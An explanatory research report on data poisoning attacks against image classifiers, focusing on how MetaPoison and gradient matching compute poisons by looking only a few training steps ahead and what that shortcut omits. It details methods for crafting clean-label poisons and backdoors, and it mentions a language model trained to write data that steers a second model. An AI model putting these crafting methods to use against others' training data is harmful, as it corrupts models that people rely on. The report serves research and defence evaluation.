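# Short-horizon bias in data poisoning attacks that look only a few training steps ahead

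## What is an optimised poison, and why is its effect costly to compute?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters a few training examples, for instance by posting images where a dataset builder's software will collect them, to try to change how the trained model behaves. These examples are called poisons, and the model that someone else trains on them is called the victim.

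*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attacker wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of a parrot as a dog, but cannot alter that photograph. The attacker instead makes changes too small to notice to a small fraction of the training images, leaves their labels correct, and waits for the victim to train a network from scratch. The trained network labels the parrot a dog with high confidence, but still classifies the eagle, the owl and the lovebird correctly, so ordinary accuracy checks show nothing wrong.

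An optimised poison is training data that an attacker has computed so that training on it pushes the victim model towards a chosen behaviour. Other poisons, such as randomly flipped labels, need no such calculation. To compute an optimised poison, the attacker must predict how each changed pixel will affect the model after a whole training run, often tens of thousands of small updates. This prediction takes a lot of computation, so attackers have used shortcuts, such as looking only a few training steps ahead. Short-horizon bias is the systematic error that results from optimising the effect after a few steps when the goal is the effect after many.

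### Targets, budgets and limits on visible change

The parrot attack is targeted, meaning it aims to change the model's prediction on one chosen test image while leaving other predictions alone. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) uses these two terms. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses "untargeted" for indiscriminate attacks.

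Researchers score a targeted attack by how often it succeeds over many attempts, and an indiscriminate attack by how much it lowers accuracy. Deep networks long resisted indiscriminate attacks well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the best attack before *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) lowered accuracy only to 91%. That paper's attack lowered it from 92% to 78%, using gradients computed through the whole training run.

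An average success rate for targeted attacks doesn't show how much success varies between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, pairing 100 plane images with each of the nine wrong labels and running eight trials per pair. On average, 79% of trials succeeded, but 59% of the pairs succeeded every time and 17% succeeded in under 40% of trials. If a researcher compares two attacks on only a few targets, either one could therefore do better, depending on the images chosen.

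The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Xu and colleagues treat 1% as typical, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 images. Attacks usually limit visible change as well. Huang and colleagues let each pixel value move by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, also allow a slight colour shift, and push the poisons back inside those limits after every update. An attack is called "clean-label" if its poisons look unaltered and keep their correct labels. Older attacks had no such limits and often began by copying a training example and giving it a wrong label.

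### The bilevel problem

Write $X_c$ for the clean training data, $X_p$ for the poisons, $Y$ for the training labels and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Let $x_t$ be the target image and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. Huang and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big)$$

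$$\text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p,\, Y;\, \theta\big).$$

The attacker searches the poisons that the limits allow for those that make a model trained on the clean and poisoned data together give the target image the attacker's label. The ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{train}}$, measures how badly the model fits its training labels. The adversarial loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is low when the model assigns $y_{\text{adv}}$ to $x_t$. For an indiscriminate attack, the inner line stays the same, and in the outer line the attacker maximises the model's loss on clean examples held back from training.

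This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation (choosing the poisons) contains another (training the victim). The poisons affect the outer objective only through the trained weights $\theta^*$, so to improve a poison, the attacker has to work out how changing a pixel would change those weights. The attacker normally can't access the victim, so they train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and do the calculation on that.

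In practice, training a deep network stops after some number of steps, $T$, without reaching the exact minimum of the loss that the formula assumes. In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019) therefore define the inner solution as the weights $\theta_T$ that the training algorithm returns. This helps the attacker, who can then write out the computation that leads from poisons to weights and differentiate it.

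### What one gradient costs

The usual training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent. At each step it draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the training loss on that batch (the slope of the loss with respect to every weight), and moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_{t-1}, X_p),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Unrolling means writing out all $T$ updates as one long computation from the starting weights to $\theta_T$. The chain rule then gives the gradient that the attacker wants:

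$$\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t \, A_{t+1} A_{t+2} \cdots A_T \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T).$$

Each term belongs to one training step. $B_t$ is the immediate effect of the poisons on the weights at step $t$. The matrices $A_{t+1}$ to $A_T$ carry that effect through the rest of the run, since changing the weights at one step alters every later gradient. For plain gradient descent, $A_t = I - \alpha H_{t-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{t-1}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. These describe the loss's curvature, or how sharply it rises in each direction of weight space. Further training therefore rescales a poison's earlier effect by different amounts in different directions.

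Reverse-mode differentiation, known in deep learning as backpropagation, evaluates this sum from the end. It starts with the gradient of the adversarial loss at the final weights, multiplies by $A_T$, then by $A_{T-1}$, and so on back to the start, adding the contribution of each $B_t$ on the way. The program can multiply these matrices by a vector without building them, so a backward step takes a small multiple of the time of a training step. That time is manageable, but memory is a problem because $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the weights around step $t$, and the backward pass needs those weights in the reverse of the order in which training produced them. Unless the program can recover the weights, it must store all $T$ sets.

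Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) note in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* that when weights fill about a gigabyte and are updated tens of thousands of times, their history is too large to store even on disk. Standard differentiation software, applied naively, also keeps the intermediate results of every operation within each step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits.

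The table gives Shaban and colleagues' order-of-magnitude figures for the computing resources that four ways of computing the gradient need, beyond those for the training run itself. $M$ is the number of weights, $N$ is the number of values the attacker can change, and $c$ is the computation needed for one training step.

| Method | Extra time | Extra memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | $cNT$ | $MN$ | Yes |
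| Reverse mode, all $T$ steps | $cT$ | $MT$ | Yes |
| Reverse mode, checkpoint every $\sqrt{T}$ steps | $cT$, with the constant doubled | $M\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |
| Reverse mode, last $K$ steps only | $cK$ | $MK$ | No |

Forward mode tracks the effect of every pixel as training proceeds, so it needs no stored history. But 500 CIFAR-10 poisons contain about 1.5 million pixel values, and time and memory both scale with that number. Checkpointing saves the weights only at intervals and reruns the steps between two checkpoints when the backward pass reaches them. For one gigabyte of weights and a run of 80,000 steps, the length of victim training in Huang and colleagues' experiments, full storage takes 80 terabytes, checkpointing takes several hundred gigabytes, and a backward pass through two steps takes two gigabytes.

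The last row of the table is a truncated backward pass, which trains the model to the end, measures the adversarial loss there, and keeps only the last $K$ terms of the sum. This saves memory and most of the backward computation, but the forward run still takes all $T$ steps and must be repeated whenever the poisons change. The regression attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) does this, re-initialising and retraining the model after each change. For a deep network, 60 rounds of updates (the number in MetaPoison) would mean 60 complete training runs. MetaPoison avoids the full forward run as well, by taking two steps from a partly trained surrogate and measuring the adversarial loss there. This report calls that shortcut a short look-ahead.

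### From exact solutions to back-gradients

The early optimised poisons were computed without unrolling. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier whose training problem software can solve exactly. The solution satisfies equations called the optimality conditions, and it must still satisfy them when a poison moves slightly. Differentiating these equations therefore gives the shift in the solution, regardless of the steps the training algorithm took to reach it. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

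The method climbs to a nearby peak of the error surface, which may not be the highest, and this limitation persists. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, found that a local search produced damaging attacks in under a second on most of their eight datasets. Proving that no better attack existed remained difficult even with an hour of computing per problem, although logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers.

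This approach is not feasible for neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that it involves inverting the matrix of second derivatives, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of weights. Approximate solvers need less computation, but they also assume that training has met its optimality conditions to high precision, and deep network training usually stops well short of that.

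In work on tuning training settings, Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the full training history by running training backwards, reconstructing each earlier set of weights from the one after it. This works for gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients. Rounding errors ruin the reconstruction unless the program saves the digits that each step would discard. With a common momentum setting, those digits take about one two-hundredth of the memory of the full history. They also used the resulting gradients to optimise training data, which is the same calculation a poisoner does with a hostile objective. Starting from ten blank images, they adjusted every pixel so that a model trained on the ten would recognise digits well.

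In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues used a method they called back-gradient optimisation. It trains the surrogate for a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, measures the loss on validation data, and then works backwards through the training run, reconstructing the weights. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this reconstruction is only approximate, because gradient descent without momentum is not exactly reversible. On a spam dataset, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. Against a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, ten poisons in a training set of 1,000 digits barely changed the error. Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously suggested that deep networks might be more resilient.

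Later writers disagreed about how much of training the 2017 attack differentiated through. In *MetaPoison* (NeurIPS 2020), Huang and colleagues describe it as unrolling "effectively the entire training objective", but elsewhere in the paper they put its number of steps at 60 to 200. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *MetaPoison*, one referee called the whole-training description "untrue" and said that the attack truncates the inner problem.

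The 2017 paper partly supports each. Training stopped after 200 steps for the small network (one hidden layer of ten neurons), after 100 and 80 for the two linear models on spam and malware data, and after 60 for logistic regression on digits. The paper gives no figure for the convolutional network. The attack shortened the training run and differentiated through all of it, so $K$ equals $T$, with $T$ far below that of a modern victim. The referee was wrong to name Biggio and colleagues among those who unroll the whole of training, because their gradient comes from the optimality conditions.

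The weak result against the convolutional network is not evidence that full differentiation fails on deep models, because several limits of the attack could each explain it. The attackers used ten poisons, made two passes over them, and relied on shortened training runs. They also optimised the poisons one at a time, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute to memory limits.

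### Why a weak attack misleads defenders

Researchers test a defence by running attacks against it, so the result depends on the attack as much as on the defence. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied defences that discard anomalous-looking examples before training. None of the existing attacks they tried could evade these defences. They then designed attacks specifically to do so, for example by clustering poisoned examples so that each looked normal beside its neighbours. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. They warned that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security".

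Testing a defence at a low poisoning rate can similarly make it look more effective than it is. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test defences against backdoors (attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the model), finds that researchers often choose low rates arbitrarily, which biases results in favour of the defences.

An inaccurate gradient also weakens an attack, and it is harder to spot than a small budget, which readers can look up. Two sets of poisons with the same size and pixel limits can differ greatly in strength because one attacker computed their effect more accurately. The risk of overrating a defence is clearest for defences that act late, by stopping training early or by adding a stage of training on clean data. An attacker who looks two steps ahead has not simulated how a poison's effect builds up before the defence acts, or how much of it survives afterwards, so part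 of the defence's good score may come from the attacker's shortcut.

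## How does MetaPoison choose poisons by looking two steps ahead?

MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work against deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. Earlier clean-label attacks mostly relied on feature collision, in which the attacker alters a training image until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target image. A model that learns the poison's label then tends to give the target the same label. This works when the victim slightly adjusts an already trained network, because the representation barely changes, but fails when the victim starts from random weights and the network learns a new representation.

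Huang and colleagues went back to the bilevel problem and approximated it with a method from meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. MetaPoison uses the same kind of short look-ahead to search for poisons instead.

### One round of crafting

The attacker begins by training 24 surrogates, each from its own random starting weights, and stops them at different points. One has trained for a single epoch (a full pass through the training data), another for two epochs, and so on up to 24. The attacker also picks the images to alter, normally from the class whose label the target should receive, and then repeats this round 60 times:

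1. Copy each surrogate's weights and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the current poisons.
2. Measure the adversarial loss on each copy and average the 24 results.
3. Differentiate that average with respect to the poisons' pixels, change the pixels to lower it, and push the poisons back inside the limits on visible change.
4. Discard the copies and train each original surrogate for one ordinary epoch on the clean data.
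5. Restart any surrogate that has reached the end of the chosen range of epochs, using new random weights.

For surrogate $j$, with current weights $\theta_0^{(j)}$, the two look-ahead steps are

$$\theta_1^{(j)} = \theta_0^{(j)} - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta_0^{(j)}\big)$$

$$\theta_2^{(j)} = \theta_1^{(j)} - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta_1^{(j)}\big)$$

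and the update to the poisons is

$$X_p \leftarrow \Pi\left[ X_p - \frac{\beta}{24} \sum_{j=1}^{24} \nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta_2^{(j)}\big) \right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the change and $\Pi$ is the projection back inside the limits. In practice, Huang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, and divided $\beta$ by ten every 20 rounds. Their adversarial loss falls below zero when the model gives the target the attacker's label.

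Each gradient in the sum has two terms. In the notation of the full-run formula, and leaving out the index $j$, it is

$$\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}} = \big(B_1 A_2 + B_2\big)\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

$B_2$ is the poisons' direct effect on the last step, and $B_1 A_2$ is their effect on the step before it, carried forward through one more update. The same formula for the victim's whole run would have 80,000 terms.

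Random batches complicate the procedure because some contain no poisons. Huang and colleagues trained on batches of 125 images, so 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images average 1.25 per batch. In every round, the attack therefore goes through a whole epoch of batches for each surrogate. Whenever a poison turns up, the attack unrolls the two steps and stores that poison's gradient, then updates all the poisons together at the end. A round of two-step look-aheads thus takes far more computation than two training steps.

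### Why the surrogates are at different stages of training

The attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or the order of its batches. Huang and colleagues also found that if they trained the network weights and the poisons together, the poisons became specialised to the weights of the last epochs and no longer steered a newly initialised network in the right direction. The poisons need to work on such a network because the victim's training starts with one.

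Staggering the surrogates addresses this. A pixel change remains after averaging across the surrogates only if it tends to lower the adversarial loss both for a network that has barely started training and for one that is many epochs in. The poison should therefore help the attacker throughout the victim's training. Restarting the surrogates adds new initial weights and keeps the training stages evenly spread.

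Huang and colleagues crafted poisons using ensembles with different numbers of surrogates. Poisons from a single surrogate were ineffective. Success rose as they added surrogates and levelled off near 24. This is strong evidence that the attack needs an ensemble, but the surrogates differ in both their starting weights and their stage of training, so it doesn't show which difference matters more.

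The evidence for restarting is weaker. Poisons succeeded in 60% of victim training runs when the surrogates restarted from new random weights, and in 51% when each surrogate kept its original initialisation. Huang and colleagues call this improvement "modest but significant". But if each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. A small effect would also make sense, since 24 surrogates already provide 24 sets of starting weights.

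One NeurIPS referee of the MetaPoison paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the attack's advantage came from solving the bilevel problem or from using an ensemble of models. The ablations show that a two-step gradient from one surrogate isn't enough, but they don't test a single surrogate with a gradient through its whole training run. The ensemble may therefore be compensating for uncertainty about the victim, for the short look-ahead, or for both.

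### Surrogates that train only on clean data

Between rounds, the surrogates train on the original images, without the attacker's changes. The poisons affect only the temporary copies, which last for two steps, so the surrogates never accumulate the poisons' effect, however many rounds the attack runs. Each look-ahead therefore estimates what the poisons would do to a model that has so far trained only on clean data, but after the first few steps the victim has already trained on poisons.

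Huang and colleagues chose clean updates deliberately. They report in a footnote to an earlier version of the paper that they also tried updating the surrogates on the poisoned images, but that clean updates "worked better in practice". They give no figures.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), a later paper, reports the opposite. It warns that poisons can overfit to a surrogate trained only on clean data. Its attack is a backdoor triggered by a small patch that the attacker adds to images from a chosen class. While crafting the poisons, the attacker periodically retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data, then continues optimising the poisons against the new weights. The paper reports that this retraining often raised success by more than 20%.

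The two findings don't directly conflict, because Souri and colleagues used a different goal and a different way of computing poisons. They also retrained on one fixed version of the poisons at a time. MetaPoison's surrogates advance by one epoch after every change to the poisons, so training them on poisoned data would leave them with the effects of many outdated versions. This difference may explain why poisoned surrogates helped in one case and not in the other, but neither paper tests it.

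The table compares the conditions under which MetaPoison optimises its poisons with those that the poisons later meet in Huang and colleagues' standard experiments.

| | Surrogates during crafting | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps with poisons present | 2, from clean-trained weights | 80,000 |
| Range of training covered | About the first 24 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1, then a tenfold cut at epochs 100 and 150 |
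| Number of models | 24, with restarts | 1 |

The victim trains for 200 epochs of 400 steps each, so $T$ is 80,000, while $K$ is 2. The attack spaces its 24 surrogate models one epoch apart, so each restarts at about epoch 24. MetaPoison is therefore also short-sighted in a way that $K$ doesn't capture, because its look-aheads start from only about the first eighth of the victim's schedule and all use the high initial learning rate. The paper describes the poisons as working "regardless" of the stage of training, but the attacker optimises them using only models at these early stages.

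### What the attack costs

For each poison, the look-aheads take $2 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 5{,}760$ forward and backward passes. The attack unrolls two training steps on each of 24 surrogates in each of 60 rounds, and backpropagating through those steps doubles the count. Huang and colleagues report that crafting 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

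That count leaves out the surrogates' own training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with *MetaPoison*, includes it by counting three steps per round instead of two, to cover the clean update, and adding the surrogates' initial training. The total is equivalent to 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. This contains a small error and should be 8,916, because surrogates with 0 to 23 epochs of initial training add up to 276 epochs, not 253.

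By the same count, differentiating through all 200 epochs in each of 60 rounds would take $200 \times 2 \times 60 = 24{,}000$ epochs for one surrogate, less than three times as many as the whole MetaPoison attack, and 576,000 for 24 surrogates. In computing time, the choice in 2020 was therefore roughly between many surrogates with a two-step look-ahead and one surrogate with a full look-ahead. A full look-ahead needed too much memory, at least with standard software, and Huang and colleagues also expected its gradients to vanish or explode. They defended using two steps with theoretical arguments and an experiment on $K$, both of which later sections examine. Engstrom and colleagues have since computed exact gradients through thousands of training steps.

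Even with the shortcut, the attack scales badly to larger datasets because each round passes through all the training data for every surrogate. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, would take MetaPoison more than 500 GPU-days.

### Results against victims trained from scratch

In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues poisoned dog images to make victim models classify a bird as a dog, and frog images to make them classify an aeroplane as a frog. They attacked ten target images per pair of classes and trained six victims per target. An attack succeeded only if the victim gave the target the attacker's chosen label. With a 1% budget, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network architecture and the pair of classes. The success rate fell most steeply as the budget dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although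 on one architecture a single altered dog image occasionally worked.

For their main experiments, Huang and colleagues crafted these poisons as part of a set of 5,000, which is every CIFAR-10 training image of one class, and then gave the victim subsets of different sizes. In a separate test on one target bird, 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 did better than 500 optimised on their own. The researchers suggest that having more adjustable pixels makes the optimisation easier. The headline rates are still a fair measure of the threat, since the victim trains on only 500 poisons, but an attacker who optimised just those 500 should expect a somewhat lower rate.

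The poisons also worked on victims that differed from the surrogates. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size lowered success somewhat, as did data augmentation, in which the victim randomly crops and flips images during training. Transfer between network architectures was uneven. Poisons crafted on ResNet20 worked much better on VGG13 than poisons crafted on VGG13 did on ResNet20.

The most realistic test was on Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service that trained image classifiers without revealing its architecture or settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. More than 15% of the attacks succeeded when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. A NeurIPS referee suggested that a victim could defeat attacks with success rates below 50% by training several models and taking a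 vote. This would work if every target were equally likely to be misclassified, but Huang and colleagues found that success varied widely between targets. If most of the models misclassified a target, the vote would return the attacker's label.

MetaPoison differentiates whatever loss the attacker chooses, so it could also pursue goals that feature collision couldn't. With a 10% poison budget, poisons spread over all ten classes made the model give a target bird an arbitrary label chosen by the attacker about half the time. Poisoned bird images also made a model fail to recognise another bird in all 20 runs. MetaPoison was much weaker as an indiscriminate attack, adding only a few percentage points of error.

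These results were a large advance in 2020, but gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, soon did better. It alters the poisons so that the gradient they produce in training points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target. It uses a single surrogate with fixed weights and doesn't unroll any training steps. In Geiping and colleagues' tests with a 1% budget on ResNet-18, a larger network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. On a small convolutional network the figures were 86% and 35%. MetaPoison was at some disadvantage because its designers had tuned it for smaller pixel changes combined with a colour shift, and Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that its settings may explain part of its poor result on the small network. The difference in compute was even larger, with gradient matching able to poison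 ImageNet in under four GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues also used gradient matching for their 900 attacks.

Gradient matching looks no further ahead than MetaPoison does. When a model takes one small training step, its adversarial loss falls roughly in proportion to how well the training gradient lines up with the adversarial gradient, so aligning the two is close to optimising a one-step look-ahead. An attack can therefore become stronger without a longer horizon. Geiping and colleagues achieved this through changes such as simulating the victim's data augmentation while crafting poisons, which raised success from 32.5% to 91% against victims that used it.

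## What does a gradient through a few steps leave out?

Each time a poison appears in a training batch, it pushes the victim's weights slightly. By the end of training, parts of that push may have vanished, lasted or grown. The attacker cares how much of the combined push remains and how far it lowers the adversarial loss. A two-step look-ahead measures each push almost as soon as it happens.

### Following a push to the end of training

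Suppose the attacker changes a poison by a tiny amount, and let $\delta_t$ be the resulting difference in the victim's weights after step $t$. Then, to a first approximation,

$$\delta_t = A_t\,\delta_{t-1} + p_t, \qquad A_t = I - \alpha H_{t-1}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the new push at step $t$, which is zero if the poison isn't in that batch, and $A_t\,\delta_{t-1}$ is what remains of the earlier pushes after that step. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive the same recursion to predict how a model would change if one training example were given less weight.

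Applying the recursion $T$ times carries every push to the end of the run. Replacing each push by its derivative with respect to the poison's pixels, $B_t$, gives the full gradient, a sum of terms $B_t \, A_{t+1} \cdots A_T \, g_T$, where $g_T$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss at the final weights. How much of a push survives depends on curvature, because one step at learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the displacement in a direction of curvature $h$ by $1 - \alpha h$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement loses a tenth of its size at every step if the curvature is 1, but only a ten-thousandth if the curvature is 0.001. If the curvature is negative, the displacement grows. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes training as forgetting what lies in the sharp directions and retaining what lies in the flat ones.

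The terms can therefore differ greatly in size. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, used the same product of matrices to estimate the effect of removing an example from a single training step. In a language model with 410 million weights, batches strongly influenced the final model for a very brief period at the start of training, then had little influence for a long time until it rose again late in training. They also explain that an early example loses influence if similar examples follow it. A MetaPoison victim trains on every poison 200 times, once per epoch, so later appearances may overwrite much of the effect of earlier ones.

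Even the full gradient, though exact as a derivative, gives only a first-order prediction of what a visible change to a poison will do, and that prediction can fail over a long run. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues found that such predictions lose accuracy as BERT and ResNet networks continue training, because two runs with slightly different data drift apart. Wang and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded however long training lasts, but only under certain assumptions, including a learning rate that falls with the square root of the step number. MetaPoison's victims, however, keep a constant learning rate for their first 40,000 steps.

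### Two ways to shorten the sum

A truncated backward pass keeps only the last $K$ terms of the full sum. A short look-ahead that starts from a surrogate's weights after step $s$ instead computes

$$\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+K} \tilde B_t \, \tilde A_{t+1} \cdots \tilde A_{s+K} \, \tilde g_{s+K}.$$

The tildes mark quantities that the attacker computes on the surrogate's path, which differs from the victim's. Both sums have $K$ terms and take about the same memory, but they approximate the full gradient in different ways.

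| | Full gradient | Truncated backward pass | Short look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes included | All $T$ steps | Last $K$ steps | $K$ steps after the starting point |
| Later steps that carry each push | All, up to step $T$ | All, up to step $T$ | At most $K-1$ |
| Where the attacker measures the adversarial loss | End of training | End of training | After step $s+K$ |
| Data behind the weights | Poisoned throughout | Poisoned throughout | Clean until step $s$ in MetaPoison |

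The terms in a truncated backward pass are correct, so its error comes entirely from the terms it omits, which with random batches are nearly all of them. In Huang and colleagues' standard setting, the last two batches of a run contain 250 images, of which on average 2.5 are poisons. A truncated backward pass with $K = 2$ would compute gradients for those two or three poisons but not for the other 497 or so. Reaching all 500 takes a whole epoch, or 400 steps. By the last epoch, the learning rate has also fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, so the same training gradient moves the weights a hundredth as far as it did early on. Bae and colleagues note that earlier work on large models unrolled only the last epoch, which can't show what data did near the start of training.

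A short look-ahead can start anywhere, so it can cover all the poisons and any stage of training. There is evidence that the starting point matters from dataset distillation, which computes a small artificial training set that teaches a model as much as possible. *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (2023) compares moving a 40-step window gradually forwards through a 120-step run, moving it gradually backwards, and placing it at random each time. Random placement worked best throughout, and with the other two methods accuracy often jumped when the window moved. This supports MetaPoison's use of surrogates at different stages of training. But that window covers a third of the run, whereas a two-step look-ahead covers one forty-thousandth of the victim's run.

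### What MetaPoison's look-ahead omits

MetaPoison follows each change that a poison makes to the weights through at most one further training step, and leaves out what later steps do to that change. In the victim's run, a change made in the first epoch passes through more than 79,000 steps. A poison with a strong but brief effect on the weights can therefore look better to the attacker than one with a weaker effect that would last.

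The look-ahead also computes the adversarial gradient at the wrong stage of training. The attacker needs to know which weight changes would change the target's label at the end of training, but MetaPoison measures this on surrogates from about the first 24 epochs. A weight change that makes a half-trained network classify a bird as a dog may have little effect on one trained for 200 epochs. Geiping and colleagues observe that gradient magnitudes vary dramatically between stages of training, and they consider it infeasible to find poisons whose gradients match the adversarial gradient at every stage.

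Finally, MetaPoison leaves out most of the displacement that the poisons have already caused. Halfway through its run, the victim has trained on every poison 100 times. Its weights have moved, which changes the pushes, the curvature and the adversarial gradient. For example, once the victim has learned to classify an altered dog confidently as a dog, that image produces only a small training gradient, so it pushes the weights less. The same image may still produce a large gradient in a surrogate that has trained only on the unaltered dog. MetaPoison includes only one step of displacement, because its second look-ahead step starts from weights that the first has already moved. The retraining in Sleeper Agent addresses this omission.

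Not all of these omissions depend on $K$. An attacker could use poisoned surrogates without increasing $K$, or look 100 steps ahead from a clean surrogate and still miss most of the displacement. A look-ahead that runs to the end of training always corrects the propagation and the adversarial gradient, but it captures the whole displacement only if it also starts at the beginning of training.

### With one step, the method becomes gradient alignment

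With $K = 1$, the look-ahead is a single update from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. For a small learning rate, the adversarial loss after that update is approximately

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0) - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, X_p).$$

The poisons affect only the last term, so the attacker lowers the loss by making the dot product as large as possible. If the network processes each image in a batch separately, the clean images contribute a constant that the attacker can ignore. The attacker then only has to align the poisons' training gradient with the adversarial gradient. A second training step adds another dot product, measured at the new weights, and a small correction for curvature.

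*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) likewise describes MetaPoison as implicitly aligning the poisons' gradients with the target's. Gradient matching aligns them explicitly, using cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. A one-step look-ahead, by contrast, favours poisons whose gradients are large as well as aligned.

The equivalence holds for plain gradient descent. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that the Adam optimiser adds terms even when $K = 1$, because it rescales each update. They used metagradients as the reward to train a language model to write training texts that would give a second model a chosen property. The method worked when they differentiated through Adam but failed when they differentiated through plain gradient descent. An attacker who simulates the wrong optimiser can therefore get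 a poor gradient, whatever the horizon.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's training gradient stays aligned with the adversarial gradient and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the adversarial loss. But the attacker optimises the alignment only at the surrogate's weights, and the result requires it along the victim's whole path. The result also doesn't rule out another set of poisons that would lower the loss much further. In the following example, a poison lowers the adversarial loss at every step but lowers it much less overall than the best poison does.

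### A worked example with two directions

Suppose a model has two weights, one in a sharp direction with curvature 1 and the other in a flat direction with curvature 0.001. The training loss is quadratic, so these curvatures never change, and the learning rate is 0.1. The attacker's gradient is 1 in the sharp direction and 0.001 in the flat one, so moving the sharp weight by one unit lowers the adversarial loss by 1, and moving the flat weight by one unit lowers it by 0.001. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not evidence about real networks.

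At every step, the poison pushes the weights by 0.1 times a vector $u$. The attacker can point $u$ in any direction, but its length must be 1, which stands in for the limits on a real poison. In a direction with curvature $h$, the recursion becomes $\delta_n = (1 - 0.1h)\,\delta_{n-1} + 0.1u$, and starting from zero it gives

$$\delta_n = u \, \frac{1 - (1 - 0.1h)^n}{h}.$$

A direction's value to the attacker after $n$ steps is $\delta_n / u$ times the attacker's gradient in that direction. After two steps, this value is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ for the sharp direction and $1 - 0.9999^2$, or about 0.0002, for the flat one. The best $u$ has components proportional to these two values, so an attacker who looks two steps ahead puts almost the whole push into the sharp direction.

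After 80,000 steps, a unit push in the sharp direction lowers the adversarial loss by 1, and a unit push in the flat direction lowers it by 0.9997. The best poison then splits its push evenly, with about 0.71 in each direction, and lowers the loss by 1.41. With the same budget, the two-step attacker's poison lowers it by only 1.00, about 29% less.

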